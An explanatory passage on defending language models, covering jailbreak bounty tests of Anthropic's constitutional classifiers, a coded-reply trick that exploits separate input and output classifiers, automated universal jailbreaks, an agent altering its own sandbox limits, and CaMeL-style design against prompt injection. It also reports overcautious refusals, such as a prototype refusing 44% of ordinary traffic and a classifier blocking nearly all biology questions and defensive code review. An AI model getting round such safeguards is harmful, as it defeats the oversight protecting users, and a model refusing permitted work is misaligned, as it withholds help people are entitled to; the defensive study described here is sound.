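The company offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all questions in the forbidden field. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. It also leaked some information, as more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question, though only four did on the hardest.

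An improved version, trained only to block information about chemical weapons, was much more practical. It blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude without the classifiers. It raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. In the February 2025 public test, one of the four successful participants found a universal jailbreak.

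*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes later versions. More testing had shown that attackers could exploit the separation between the two classifiers. For example, a request could set up a code, and the classifier that read only the answer would miss the harmful content in the coded reply. The researchers replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. This was more robust but used 50% more compute, so they added a first classifier that uses less compute and passes on only suspicious exchanges.

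In the final version, the cheap first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers that Claude computes anyway as it writes. For a model with $L$ layers and $d$ numbers per layer, such a probe takes about $2Ld$ operations per token. With 46 layers and 4,096 numbers, that is about 377,000 operations, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate language model. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the final score combined both classifiers:

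$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}} .$$

The table compares the four versions. An attack counts as a serious flaw if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| Version | Attempts by testers | Serious flaws found | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
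| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a fall in computing overhead to roughly 1% for the final version. A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million exchanges, compared with about 10,000 alarms from the imaginary filter above.

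The gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few flaws. At the first version's rate of 13 flaws in 695,000 attempts, they would have found an average of 3.7 in 198,000. If each attempt had the same independent chance of finding a flaw, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by luck. The evidence that the final version is more robust than the exchange classifier is weaker still, since the exchange classifier's rate would have produced only 1.8 flaws on average.

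None of the paid testers found a universal jailbreak for the last two versions. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty programme did find some for the two-stage version without the probe, after substantial effort and with automated tools. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, February 2026) reported a fully automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against constitutional classifiers.

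### Is the narrow scope what made them work?

Adaptive attackers beat most of the prompt filters that Nasr and colleagues tested more than 90% of the time, whereas Anthropic's constitutional classifiers held up against thousands of hours of attack with few serious failures. One difference is that the classifiers covered a narrow field. Few ordinary users ask how to purify a nerve agent, so a strict filter for such questions affects few people. But a hidden instruction to forward a document can look just like a normal business email.

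Sharma and colleagues tested their improved method with two constitutions, which allows a rough comparison of narrow and broad scope. With the constitution for chemical weapons alone, the method added 0.38 percentage points to refusals of ordinary traffic. With the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it wrongly refused about 1.74%. The later system also covered the broader field but refused only 0.05%, so better methods can make up for a wider scope, at least up to a point.

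Anthropic's experience with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, suggests that how well a classifier can guard a system depends mainly on how clearly forbidden requests differ from permitted ones. Fable 5 also has classifiers for cybersecurity, where the two overlap. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. The second most dangerous includes penetration testing, in which professionals break into a system with its owner's permission. Its legitimacy depends on who is doing it and with what authority, which a classifier often can't tell from the text. Anthropic therefore blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin.

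Even so, Amazon researchers found a bypass within days of the launch, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic took it offline for more than two weeks. A retrained classifier then blocked that technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often.

A guard is hard to test when people disagree about what counts as a miss, and here they dispute whether the original classifier made a mistake at all. Anthropic showed the government's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who said that the model had refused to review code for security problems but complied when asked to "fix this code". In her account, quoted by Willison (2026), this was an ordinary defensive request, and a model that refused it would be worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic also says that weaker models could find the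 same flaws.

Biology is a more direct example, because the earlier classifiers covered it too. They forbade only content related to weapons and refused very little. Anthropic feared that Fable 5 could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, so it blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, explains why a line is hard to draw. Developing a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new rules diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. This figure measures convenience, not how many dangerous requests the new rules let through.

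The attacker's goal is another reason for the classifiers' success. Building a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs good answers about nearly all of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on their best tester, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If each answer has an independent 60% chance of being detailed enough, the chance of getting ten in a row is

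$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.6\% .$$

The same arithmetic applies to attacks that hide stop signs from cars. The independence assumption matters here too, since a universal jailbreak is a single trick that gets a model to answer every question. Someone using prompt injection to steal a document needs to succeed only once, so a guard with the same error rate would give much less protection.

At least three of the prompt filters that failed were also much smaller models than Anthropic's, and Sharma and colleagues found that robustness rose with classifier size and the amount of training data. The attacks and the definitions of success differed too. Narrowness probably helped by making strict thresholds practical, but we can't tell from these comparisons how much of the success was due to it.

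### Testing and monitoring a guard

A designer should test a guard on the inputs it will receive, against attackers who know how it works. A good score against attacks from another domain is a poor substitute, as shown by the malware detector that resisted only changes to pixels. The tests should include both crude and optimised attacks, and they should use human attackers as well as software, since people have broken language-model defences that withstood automated attacks.

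Tests should also cover the whole system. During the first bounty programme, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak against Anthropic's prototype. The classifier had flagged the answers, but a programming error then let up to 128 more tokens through. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the error.

A learned guard needs repeated testing, because the data, the guard and the model it protects all change. Robustness can fall much more than clean accuracy, as it did on tissue images from a new hospital, so monitoring ordinary errors may not reveal the loss. Retraining can also introduce new problems, so after fixing a bypass, a designer needs to test the guard against old attacks and new variants of the latest one, and check the rate of false alarms.

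Limiting the number of attempts makes an attack harder. If an operator closes an account after ten blocked attempts, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, one account gives the attacker about a 10% chance, and it takes ten accounts to raise that to about 63%. The limit helps if accounts are hard to obtain, but not if the attacker has a copy of the guard to practise on, as with Cylance, or can prepare the attack on a similar model.

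Blocked attempts also alert the defender. Anthropic notes that it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers, and update the classifiers if those users had found a weakness. It did neither during the public test, which made the test easier than a real attack. The test was also easier because participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out.

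### Limiting the harm of a miss

Since no guard catches everything, the rest of the system has to limit what a successful attack can do. After the Cylance bypass, the CERT Coordination Center advised organisations to also check files on the network and the mail server, and developers to keep using signatures and fixed rules alongside machine learning.

How much a second guard adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. If each misses 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when their errors are independent, but 10% do when the same attacks fool both. Attacks often transfer between similar models, so a second classifier trained in the same way as the first may add little. This may be part of why Anthropic's probe was useful. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers'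 scores did with each other.

For agents that use tools, a more thorough approach is to make sure that hidden instructions can't choose the agent's actions. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), does this with ordinary software around the language model. Suppose that a user asks an agent to read a supplier's latest email and send the delivery date to a colleague, Priya. The system would work as follows:

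1. A language model that sees only the user's request writes a plan as a short program, in a restricted form of the programming language Python. The program finds the email, extracts the date, looks up Priya's address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program and makes all the calls to tools.
3. To extract the date, the interpreter passes the email to a second language model. This model has no access to tools and can only return a value of the requested kind.
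4. The interpreter labels every piece of data with its origin. Anything computed from the email carries the email's label.
5. Before each call to a tool, the interpreter compares the labels with rules set in advance. One rule might be that private data may go only to addresses from the user's own contacts. If a call breaks a rule, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

A hidden instruction in the email to send the company's contracts to a stranger would fail, because the model that writes the plan never reads it and the second model, which does, can't send anything. Rewording the instruction wouldn't help, since the protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack. But the attacker can still make the second model return a false date, which Priya will then receive.

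*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, which restricts what a program may do in general. If a sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still leak data in a plausible message. CaMeL instead checks each call based on where its data came from. The paper also criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because several of its features make it hard to prove where information can flow. It recommends a simpler language built for security.

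This design makes the agent less useful. It has to plan its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so it can't safely carry out a request such as "do whatever this email asks", where the actions depend on the email's contents. Someone also has to write rules for every tool. Loose rules let attacks through, while strict ones make the agent prompt users for permission so often that they may learn to grant it without looking. These drawbacks are minor for routine tasks with predictable steps and serious for open-ended ones.

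Restrictions can fail in practice too. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports on a talk by the security researcher Ariel Fogel about agents with conventional safeguards. In some attacks, a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands the attack needed. In others, the agent's own output changed the limits of its sandbox. Fogel also discussed Meta's rule of thumb that an agent working without human approval should have at most two of three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. He considers this rule helpful but incomplete, since researchers have shown attacks that need only two.

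### Official guidance

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also favours limiting the harm. In December 2025, David C, one of its technical directors, compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form that expects ordinary data, such as a name. Developers can prevent this completely by sending commands and data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable.

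He suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into misusing its own. His main advice is to restrict what the system can do with safeguards that are not themselves language models. A model reading a stranger's email, for instance, should have no more power than the stranger would. Marking untrusted text and training models to prioritise trusted instructions can make attacks harder. But he warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways, and against any product that claims to stop prompt injection completely. Operators should also log what the model reads, writes and does, because a series of failed tool calls may mean that someone is still refining an attack.

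The corresponding US document is the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, NIST AI 100-2, whose current edition dates from March 2025. It gives designers and regulators a common vocabulary for attacks and defences. According to NIST (2025), the document also discusses possible defences and the limits of some existing ones, and the agency plans to update it every year.

Willison says that in application security "99% is a failing grade", which is reasonable where attackers can keep trying and a single success does serious harm. A spam filter that stops 99% of junk mail is still useful, because each miss wastes only a few seconds of the user's time. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.
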